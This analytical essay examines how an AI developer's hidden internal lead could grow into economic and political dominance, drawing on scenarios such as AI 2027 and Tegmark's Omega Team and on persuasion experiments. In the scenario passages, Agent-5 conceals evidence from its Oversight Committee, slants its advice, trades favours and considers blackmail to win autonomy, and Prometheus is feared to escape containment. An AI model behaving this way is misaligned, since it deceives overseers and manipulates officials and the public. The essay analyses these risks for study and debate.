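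America's allies know less than its main adversary does. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the British AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the company doesn't have to share models it uses only internally. The allies get limited access to Agent-3 in August, a month before Agent-4 replaces it as the company's best model.

In July, other American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds to the competition by announcing that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. The public does not hear of Agent-4 until October, when a whistleblower gives the New York Times an internal memo on the signs that it is misaligned. The newspaper's article also cites tests of Agent-4's abilities in persuasion,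 bioweapons and most office work. The leak leads to a political backlash and government oversight.

The public learns of each new model sooner, after six months, then four, then one, but OpenBrain makes more progress in the last of these periods than in either of the others. From January to July, its algorithmic progress runs at 3 times the ordinary rate for two months, 4 times for three months and 10 times for one, which adds up to 28 months of ordinary progress. In the single month between Agent-4 and the leak, at 50 times the ordinary rate, it makes 50 months of progress. A rule requiring companies to report a new model within, say, 30 days would have exposed Agent-2 early enough for outsiders to respond, but would have exposed Agent-4 no sooner than the whistleblower did.

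### Keeping secrets from a state

Tegmark's Omega Team hides its lead from everyone throughout its rise. It uses shell companies, but its best protection is that nobody suspects it. Spies have no reason to look at a company that seems to be doing nothing unusual.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that companies attract every intelligence agency in the world by announcing that they are building superhuman AI. He distinguishes a model's weights from "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs needed to build it. Stealing the weights of a 2024 model would not have helped China much. He most fears the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, because China could use it immediately and any American lead would vanish. The algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier, since the companies are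 developing them now. He estimates that they could be worth as much to China as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power.

Aschenbrenner wrote that in 2024 thousands of people had access to the companies' most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and that anyone could look through the office windows. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of the leading laboratories, but it rated itself at level 0 on its own published scale of 0 to 4, on which only level 4 would give a company any chance against a determined effort by the most capable states. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its first priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the odds of theft below 10%.

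RAND, an American research organisation that has also studied how to protect model weights, supports the distinction between weights and algorithmic insights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Algorithms improve so fast that a thief who took a few years' worth of insights could save much time and hardware. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement that supports the theft scenario in *AI 2027*, also rates the security of weights and algorithmic secrets separately.

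Aschenbrenner also gives the best reason to doubt that leaks are inevitable. People at quantitative trading firms told him that they could ruin their employer's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their secrets. He thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, and that a company could vet and monitor a group that small. Trading firms, however, do not have to defend against a state that would spend billions of dollars to break in.

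The further behind its rivals are, the more a developer gains from secrecy. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has two American rivals about a month behind it. China is more than six months behind, but it has spies in every leading American company and steals Agent-2, as it does in the earlier scenario. Perfect secrecy would gain OpenBrain perhaps a month over its American rivals, because they would find most of the same ideas themselves, and more than six months over China.

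Aschenbrenner wants better security partly for the sake of safety. He argues that a company with a lead of one or two years could slow down to make its AI safe, while a company with a lead of one or two months could not. But his proposed measures include strict separation of teams, constant monitoring of staff and less freedom to leave, which would keep information from the public as well as from China. *AI 2027* shows this conflict when OpenBrain removes potential whistleblowers in the name of security. The October leak would not have happened if OpenBrain had removed all of them.

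### Secrecy at home

*AI Behind Closed Doors* is mainly about regulators and voters, who have no spies inside AI companies. Apollo's researchers expect companies to keep more of their best systems in-house, for two reasons. First, a company may earn more by using an AI that can do research to build its successor than by selling it to customers, since the AI could turn a staff of hundreds of researchers into the equivalent of tens of millions. Second, if the first company to reach human-level AI can take the whole market, every release gives competitors a tool that could help them get there first.

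Companies have held models back. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and kept Voice Engine, a speech model, in-house for over a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that delays of six months or more are possible, but not that companies wait to gain power. Apollo's researchers attribute the Voice Engine delay to caution, and commend it. They also admit they found little public evidence about internal use of any kind.

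Their scenario of undetected power accumulation then goes roughly as follows:

1. A company sets off a software intelligence explosion in-house. Outsiders who watch for large purchases of chips or electricity notice nothing.
2. The company comes to rely on an AI workforce that it can copy at will and run day and night. It can now outcompete firms with human staff in almost any industry.
3. The usual checks on corporate power weaken. Regulators work too slowly to follow what the company is doing, and workers have little leverage over an employer that hardly needs them.
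4. The company acquires abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without any democratic control over them.
5. Power over the state follows, with or without a plan. Governments may come to depend on the company's AI for advice and critical operations. Or a small group may use the AI to stage a coup.

In the example for the last step, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. They may set out to gain power, or start harmlessly and drift into it. Ordinary corporate abuse needs subordinates, who talk and leave paper trails, but an AI could find people's weaknesses, write persuasive messages and coordinate the scheme without involving anyone else.

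Even a modest acceleration would make outsiders' knowledge go out of date faster. In the primer's worked example, AI raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. A regulator whose information is six months old would then be missing what used to be a year of progress.

The lead is hardest to keep secret in the second step. A company can hide research inside its own data centres, but it cannot avoid attention while taking over one industry after another. Competitors lose customers, tax offices see the profits and journalists ask how a firm with so few employees produces so much. Tegmark's Omega Team uses separate companies to avoid this attention, though each one adds employees, contracts and accounts that could expose the team. A company could also wait and use its lead only at the end, but it would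 then give up the income and influence that the earlier steps were meant to bring. The political version in the last step is easier to hide, because advice to officials leaves fewer traces than sales do.

### What outsiders can observe

Computing power is the hardest part of an AI project to conceal. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's computers draw up to 6 gigawatts in 2026, and diplomats who consider an arms control treaty note that large data centres are hard to miss. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to serve customers or to design the next model. In June 2027 OpenBrain needs only 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and another 25% for experiments. Counting every chip would show which companies could have a large lead, but not whether one of them did. If the main gains come from software, as Apollo's researchers expect, progress accelerates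 while the number of chips hardly changes, so this kind of monitoring fails when it is most needed.

Regulation could fill the gap by requiring companies to report what they run internally, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that companies have few duties to disclose internal development and use, and that most of their obligations start when they release a system. Public criticism often leads companies to fix visible problems in released systems, but internal systems don't get this scrutiny.

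Apollo's researchers are somewhat more hopeful about the wording of the law. They examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of them. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. Both findings can be true, because a regulator that may demand information about an internal model still has to know the model exists. OpenBrain's agreement with the British institute shows how much the definition of "deploy" can matter.

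Employees are the remaining people who could reveal the lead. In *AI 2027*, the public finds out through one person, after the company has removed others who might have leaked. The more research a company automates, the fewer people need to know about its best model. At the extreme, as Apollo's researchers point out, only the chief executive might have access, or only other AI systems, and then nobody would be left to leak.

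### Unreleased models in 2026

By late 2026 there was good evidence that at least two companies had internal leads. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

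Some of what these models can do was already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The companies could have kept the proofs secret, as a developer that wanted to hide its lead would have done, but attacks on other companies' systems are much harder to conceal.

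In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputes that stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company is behaving like the Omega Team, which hides the existence of its AI. But outsiders don't know how large the lead is. "Far more powerful" is the judgement of anonymous employees, many of whom are worried, and it can't be converted into a number of months.

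These employees want to hold models back because they think the models are unsafe, while the companies in the scenarios mostly do so for advantage. The effect on the lead is the same, because a model withheld for safety can still do research inside the company. OpenBrain also cites Agent-2's dangers as a reason to withhold it, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer was acting from caution or ambition.

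Public models give some idea of how quickly others catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own capabilities index, a difference in scores about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

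The followers have sometimes come closer than that. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that the other leading American models he listed scored 53.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. If so, the public scores understate the lag.

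We can't tell from a short lag alone how much Chinese researchers stole. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China would stay competitive mainly by obtaining American algorithmic secrets, and a Chinese model three months behind fits that prediction. It would also fit if Chinese researchers were simply good at their work and learned from published papers and released models. Either way, a company that releases a model can expect others to match it within months, which strengthens the incentive to release less.

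None of these figures measures an internal lead, because they all compare models that people outside the companies can use. Suppose a follower's public model lags the leader's by L months, the leader keeps its models in-house for H months before release, and the follower keeps its own for h months. The gap between what the two have in-house is then

in-house gap = L + H − h.

The lag between public releases matches the real gap only if both companies wait equally long before releasing a model. If the leader waits six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the follower waits one, a public lag of three months means a real gap of eight. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same point about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They thought the real gap was longer than a month because OpenAI had probably been working on o1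 for many months and had something about as good as R1 well before then.

Raschka's 93 days puts L, the gap between public releases, at about three months. Mills's sources gave no value for H, the time American companies hold a model before releasing it, and no public information establishes h, the same delay at Moonshot. Assuming Moonshot releases its models as soon as it has them, the internal lead would be three months if the American companies do the same, and nine months if they wait as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

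## Turning the lead into money and industry

A company that is a few months ahead can earn money by selling access to its AI, which gives rivals and officials a good idea of what the AI can do, or by keeping the AI in-house and selling what it makes. OpenBrain mostly does the first and the Omega Team the second. But a company can only buy what others are willing to sell, so the scenarios that end in economic dominance add a further stage, in which AI systems direct factories and robots that build more factories and robots.

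### The Omega Team's businesses

In the version of Tegmark's story that Nautilus printed, the team starts earning on Prometheus's first evening. It uses Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories and writes a small single-purpose program for each. The team runs these programs on rented Amazon servers, under thousands of false names it registered months earlier. Every dollar spent on servers brings in more than two. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day until it reaches about $1 million a day, above which the earnings would attract attention.

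Computer games look like the best next product. The team thinks it could turn $1 million of computing into $250 million of sales in a week. Its security specialist objects that nobody yet knows what goals Prometheus has. The task programs run inside a sealed virtual machine, with one file going in and one coming out, but a game needs full access to the customer's computer and could carry hidden code onto the internet. The team rules out all other complex software for the same reason, giving up a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It settles on films, which it considers safe because people only watch them, and chooses animation so that nobody will ask who the actors are.

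The media company takes in $10 million a day after one month and over $100 million a day after three. In between, its revenue doubles about every 18 days, compared with every eight hours at the start. Growth slows even though Prometheus keeps improving, because viewers have to hear about the site and decide to pay. At $100 million a day, the company would earn about $36 billion a year, close to the $35 billion that OpenBrain earns in 2026.

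| Business | What Prometheus supplies | What other people supply | What could expose the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tasks | Programs that do the tasks | Customers, rented servers, payments | Unusually high earnings |
| Animated series | Scripts, pictures, voices, music | Viewers, advertising, office staff | A journalist who visits the invented studios |
| Data centres | Blueprints | Land, builders, ordinary hardware | Staff who ask what the computers are doing |
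| Technology companies | Research reports, inventions | Scientists, workshops, patents, drug trials | Ownership records, or too many breakthroughs at once |

The technology companies depend most on outsiders. The team still fears that Prometheus could escape, so it refuses to build robotic factories that the AI could control. Instead it hires large numbers of scientists and engineers at several sites and sends them Prometheus's reports, pretending that researchers at the other sites wrote them. Progress is limited by how fast people can understand the reports and build what they describe. Within two years the engineers make the best computer hardware in the world, which the team keeps for Prometheus. Other companies that the team secretly owns sell better batteries, solar panels and robots.

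I find the secrecy least believable at this stage. Journalists already suspect a powerful AI when the media company takes off, and the team has to run a disinformation campaign and hire real screenwriters as cover. The scientists would be harder to fool, because they would want to meet the brilliant colleagues who keep sending them finished theories and would discuss them with friends in the field.

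### OpenBrain's revenue and the special economic zones

OpenBrain's $35 billion does not cover the $40 billion that Kokotajlo and colleagues have it spend on computing in 2026. Investors pay the difference because they expect much larger profits later. A company that hid its AI as completely as the Omega Team does could not raise money this way and would have to grow from its own earnings. OpenBrain therefore needs to release something impressive from time to time, even though it makes faster progress by keeping its best models for research. Agent-1-mini, which it releases in late 2026, costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and puts OpenBrain clearly ahead of its competitors again.

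The physical build-up begins in 2028. In the race ending, the United States and China both set up special economic zones, mainly to speed up a military build-up. In these zones, the government waives most regulations and an AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who lost their jobs to AI come to work in the zones for very high pay. The AI tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each part of a factory. Some factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

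The slowdown ending describes in more detail how a company could get the factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting 10% of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, and Kokotajlo and colleagues note that it could buy the factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares; half a percent would be $50 billion. Factory owners are also eager to become partners, and the government backs the project. Output is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

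The scenario's notes acknowledge that no industry has ever converted its assembly lines so quickly. They justify the pace on the grounds that superintelligent AI would supervise every worker by phone and track every delivery. They also cite, as weak evidence, a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time.

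### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in which physical production could accelerate once AI can do the thinking. In the first, AI directs human workers. They guess that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people leaving office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level. In the second stage, robots do all the work, including making more robots, so production can keep doubling without more people. In the third, atomic-scale machines copy themselves faster still, because small things take less time to build.

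They expect this industrial explosion to start after the software intelligence explosion and run more slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but would need years to build a million robots.

How fast the robots could double at first is the figure that matters most for a company with a short lead. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce about one dollar of value a year for every two dollars of buildings and equipment. If they put all of that value into new buildings and equipment, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster.
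- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer would do work worth $240,000 a year, and so pay for itself in five months. New factories, and the extra cost of building them in a hurry, raise this to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour might bring it back down to about a year.

Both methods give a doubling time of roughly a year, although the note gives "a few years" at one point. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. *AI 2027* also has its robot economy doubling in about a year, partly because a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. *AI 2027* cites Forethought's work and largely agrees with it, so its estimate is not independent support.

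Later doublings should be quicker because manufacturers learn from experience. Across the whole economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times. If robots follow the same pattern, their growth rate would double after every three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on animals, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These examples show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but give little idea of when anyone could build machines that do it. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note and admit that one slow-to-build type of equipment could delay all the rest.

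### How long it takes to outgrow everyone else

Suppose a company produces 0.5% of world output. That is more than $500 billion a year, or about 15 times what the Omega Team's media company earns after three months. If its output doubles every T years while everyone else's grows by 3% a year, a company with a starting share of s equals the rest of the world after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) ÷ (ln 2/T − ln 1.03) years.

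The table also shows a starting share of 25%, roughly that of the United States.

| Doubling time | Time to equal the rest, from 0.5% | Time to equal the rest, from 25% | Share after six months, from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17 years | 3.5 years | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 8 years | 1.7 years | 0.7% |
| 3 months | 1.9 years | 5 months | 1.9% |
| 1 month | 8 months | 7 weeks | 24% |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain never hides a model from the public for more than about six months. In that time, a company that doubled its output every year would grow from 0.5% to 0.7% of world output. Even if its growth rate doubled with every three doublings of output, it would need more than three and a half years to match the rest of the world. Only the Omega Team stays hidden for its whole build-up. Any other company on this path would have to do most of its growing while its rivals and government could see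 it.

The result depends just as much on how fast everyone else grows. If the rest of the world doubled its output every two years instead of growing by 3% a year, the company would take 15 years to catch up instead of eight. If it doubled every year, the company would never catch up. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy would still roughly double every year under the slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, but the technology would be spread widely, so fast growth need not leave anyone dominant.

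### From a country to a company

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Its main argument is that AI and robots would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the largest economy would keep pulling further ahead. The paper acknowledges that most economists do not expect this acceleration.

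Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. The leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with its allies, to outgrow the others. The spread of technology is a bigger problem, because followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. An American AI that told German workers how to build better robots would leave the robots, and much of the know-how, in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

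Much of this applies to a company too. The feedback from output to labour works the same way whoever owns the robots, and the company would also have to produce more than half of world output. It could more easily keep its technology to itself, since its managers can decide not to sell it, whereas a government would have to stop many competing firms from selling. But a company starts far smaller than a country and has less time, because its monopoly ends when a rival catches up.

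An appendix to Tom Davidson's analysis estimates how fast a company would have to grow to exceed the world's current productive physical capital, about $400 trillion. A company that had somehow acquired $1 trillion of it, and then had nine months before a rival caught up, would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected the first doublings to take about a year and thought the company would probably fail. He later added that the company would by then have much better AI than he had assumed, which made success more plausible.

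In the discussion under a forum copy of the post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson describes the version he now considers most plausible, though he would still bet against the company. The company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of physical capital, which doubles in a month at first and then faster. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of capital, $250 billion passes $400 trillion in about four months, within the six-month lead. The first month is the hard part, because a one-month doubling is about 12 times as fast as the initial speed that he and Hadshar estimated.

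Other firms could also hold out for a large share of the gains. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. He thinks a newcomer would need many months to replicate its work, even with far better AI, because ASML keeps its secrets on isolated computers and in its employees' heads. If the AI company offered poor terms, ASML could wait a few months and deal with the next one. A commenter replied that a leader with superintelligent AI would not let the next company catch up. It might, for instance, persuade the government to pool all the country's computers in one project under its leadership. That might work, but the outcome would then depend more on politics than on economic growth.

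An economic lead might not let a company or country dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, though he thinks a large enough technological lead would eventually overcome nuclear deterrence. The leader in AI might not even become the leader in industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build AI and still win the industrial one.

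### Adoption, regulation and testing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture of sudden growth in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the economy slowly because adoption, regulation and testing in the physical world all take time. Similarly, in one of the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), companies take years to fit AI into complex business processes because they have to customise it, review its security and train their staff.

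*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by one of the scenario's co-authors, separates two kinds of delay that sceptics expect. Limited computing power, for example, could keep AI from improving quickly, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories could keep it from changing the economy quickly. If both kinds are serious, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then improves a little further, and this cycle repeats over decades. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain instead reaches superintelligence in December 2027, before there is a significant robot economy, and the superintelligence then works on shortening the remaining delays.

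Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the AI would still need physical experiments to design robots, but far fewer than human experts do, because it would have excellent simulations and data from the large robot fleets that companies such as Tesla would have built by 2027. They are less optimistic about medicine, where new treatments still move through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace. Tegmark's scenario also leaves the team's cancer drug in the middle of clinical trials.

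I think the sceptics are right about heavy industry but wrong about digital services. Nobody needs a permit to sell cartoons or transcriptions, and a new customer can start within minutes, so a company with a secret lead could plausibly earn tens of billions of dollars before these delays mattered much, enough to pay for a great deal of research. The delays would matter much more to a company trying to own half of the world's factories, mines and power stations, because almost all of that growth depends on planning permission, safety inspections and grid connections.

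*AI 2027* deals with regulation mainly through special economic zones, and it compares the industrial build-up to the Second World War, when governments converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Davidson and Hadshar note that builders have finished very ambitious factories in under a year. But only a government can waive its own rules or put an economy on a war footing, so a company that wanted the number of robots to double every year, let alone every month, would have to win over officials who could also stop it.

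## Gaining political influence through persuasion and advice

A company that needs a government to waive its rules has to win over either the officials in charge or the voters who choose them. In the scenarios, AI can help by persuading voters to elect governments the company likes, by advising officials until they rely on it, or by planning the company's political moves, such as whom to lobby and when, better than opponents plan theirs.

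The scenarios tend not to distinguish between persuasion, advice and planning, but each has its own requirements. Persuasion has to change what people believe. An adviser only has to be useful to officials who can't check most of its advice. A good plan can work with what people already want, so it may not change anyone's mind.

| Mechanism | What the company needs | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|
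| Persuading the public | A large audience that trusts it, and elections that turn opinion into power | Rival media and parties, and rulers who do not depend on votes |
| Advising officials | Regular access, and advice clearly better than the alternatives | Officials with independent staff or another company's AI |
| Out-planning opponents | Knowledge of what each player wants, and money or people to carry out the plan | Opponents who cooperate with each other or plan equally well |

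### The Omega Team's news channels and elections

In the story as Nautilus printed it, Tegmark's Omega Team starts with the public. Within a year, its media company adds news channels that are free, carry no advertising and lose money on purpose. The company hires talented investigative reporters at high salaries and pays anyone who reveals something newsworthy. It usually breaks stories first, often because the team's AI, Prometheus, found them by monitoring the internet. The team credits those stories to citizen journalists. In politically divided countries, the team runs a channel for each side under apparently different owners. Where governments censor the news, the team complies, and Prometheus works out which corrupt local politicians the channels can expose and whom to bribe.

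The team spends about two years gaining trust before it starts persuading in earnest. Its channels then tone down old conflicts between countries and give plenty of airtime to scientists who favour disarmament, while its films dramatise nuclear war. Its online courses include "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts viewers' opinions a little and makes them want to watch the next one.

Support grows for a programme of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. The cuts, free trade and open borders all weaken states. Democracy gives the team's media more influence over who governs, and the socially responsible companies, which the team owns, take over services that governments used to provide. Parties with this programme win landslides in one country after another,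 with candidates whom Prometheus picked. The team's companies also set up a charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget eventually far exceeds that of all governments combined. Many people feel more loyal to it than to their own government, and it gradually becomes a world government in all but name.

The team wins political support through spending as well as persuasion. Its companies give community jobs to people whose old employers they ruined, and polls show that most voters think their lives are improving. Tegmark points out that the poorest half of the world's population had earned only about 4% of global income, so the team can win these people over with a modest share of its profits. But doubling their income would cost more than $4 trillion a year, over a hundred times what the media company is earning after three months, so the team could not pay for this without its industrial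 companies.

Planning matters at least as much. The programme takes popular ideas from both the right and the left, so neither can oppose all of it. The old industries all ask for bailouts and end up competing for the same limited public money. The few dictators who refuse to be bought fall in orchestrated coups or uprisings, which news channels alone could not have achieved.

The whole plan takes years and has to wait for elections. A company like OpenBrain, whose rivals are only months behind, would lose its lead before the persuasion phase began.

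### Agent-5's influence on OpenBrain and Washington

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI gains power without first winning over the public. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. In November, most Americans support negotiating a pause with China. By then, Agent-5 needs the approval of only the few people who decide how much it may do without supervision.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, trust in OpenBrain's AI begins with earlier models. From June, Agent-3 advises the company on how to divide its resources and manage its relationship with the government. Managers are sceptical at first, but its short-term advice keeps turning out well. Agent-3 is less helpful on decisions whose effects are hard to judge, because it tends to flatter. OpenBrain thus learns to trust its AI on questions where people can see the results, and later relies on a much more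 capable AI for questions where they can't.

Agent-5 learns the company's internal politics from its emails and chat messages. It knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop it, and ensures none appears. Evidence in its favour arrives quickly and looks excellent. It presents prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy, such as running power plants, lobbying for OpenBrain and attacking Chinese computers. The committee has already decided things are probably fine, and China is only three months behind, so the committee agrees to give Agent-5 more autonomy.

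In December, powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5. Almost all of them use it for hours a day, and losing it would soon feel like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. Agent-5 starts to slant its advice and trade favours, for instance by suggesting that a certain senator might support an official's plans in return for help with her own. It mostly obeys the rules, though it might blackmail an especially stubborn official if it were very sure that nobody would find out. By mid-2028 the authorities accept almost all its recommendations. It then convinces the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders overcome their reluctance to take humans out of the loop.

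Agent-5's task is easier because the people it advises already want most of what it wants. OpenBrain's managers want a more autonomous product, and the President wants to beat China. Opponents would be harder to win over. In October, many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write little about how Agent-5 deals with them.

The influence also belongs to Agent-5, not to OpenBrain's owners. A developer would gain it only if the AI served the developer while advising everyone else, as the secretly loyal systems in Kastner's story do.

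### What the persuasion experiments found

Several large experiments have measured how much a conversation with AI changes people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while a summary of the version later published in *Science* gives 42,357.

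The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Their results suggest that a company whose internal models were far ahead in general ability might be only slightly ahead in persuasion, unless it also had better training methods that it kept to itself. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and they project about 3.2 points for a hundred times as much. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. With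 its help, a small open model moved opinion by about 9 points instead of 6, and matched one of the GPT-4o versions.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive models made the largest number of factual claims, but they were also less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were wrong.

Chatbots also changed voters' opinions of candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a ballot measure in Massachusetts. In the study of the American presidential election, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*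 (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Across the four experiments, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns might produce different results.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven AI models with political campaign videos in experiments on 19,145 Americans. On one immigration question, a conversation with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. However, the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

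Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a harder test across 18,978 conversations. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly. The debaters matched the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 at once. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write.

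AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with AI about a real petition or an unrelated topic. The petition conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A party could perhaps gain votes in the same way by getting its supporters to turn out, though voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

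### What remains untested

The participants in these experiments were all members of the public, paid for their attention. Senators and generals might be harder to persuade, because they have advisers, a public record and colleagues who would notice a sudden change of mind. They might also be easier to persuade if they were busy and flattered to have sole access to the world's best AI. None of the experiments included enough senior officials to show which is more likely.

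No one in these experiments worked with an AI for months and saw its advice succeed. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest, with a dataset of 770 Italian adults who talked with AI in four waves. Four conversations are still very different from hours of daily use, and these participants did not depend on the AI for their work.

The experiments also gave each person one persuader at a time. In a real campaign, someone who had just talked with one side's AI could ask the other side's AI for a reply. The experiments did not test planning either, since the researchers decided who talked with whom and when.

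### The case for a low ceiling

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that persuasion brings much power. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasts until an election a month later, and one voter in ten has such a conversation. Average opinion would then move by 0.4 points, which could decide a very close election but would not produce the Omega Team's landslides. Even if every voter had the conversation, the lasting change would be 4 points. More conversations might increase the effect, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point to theories that there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded.

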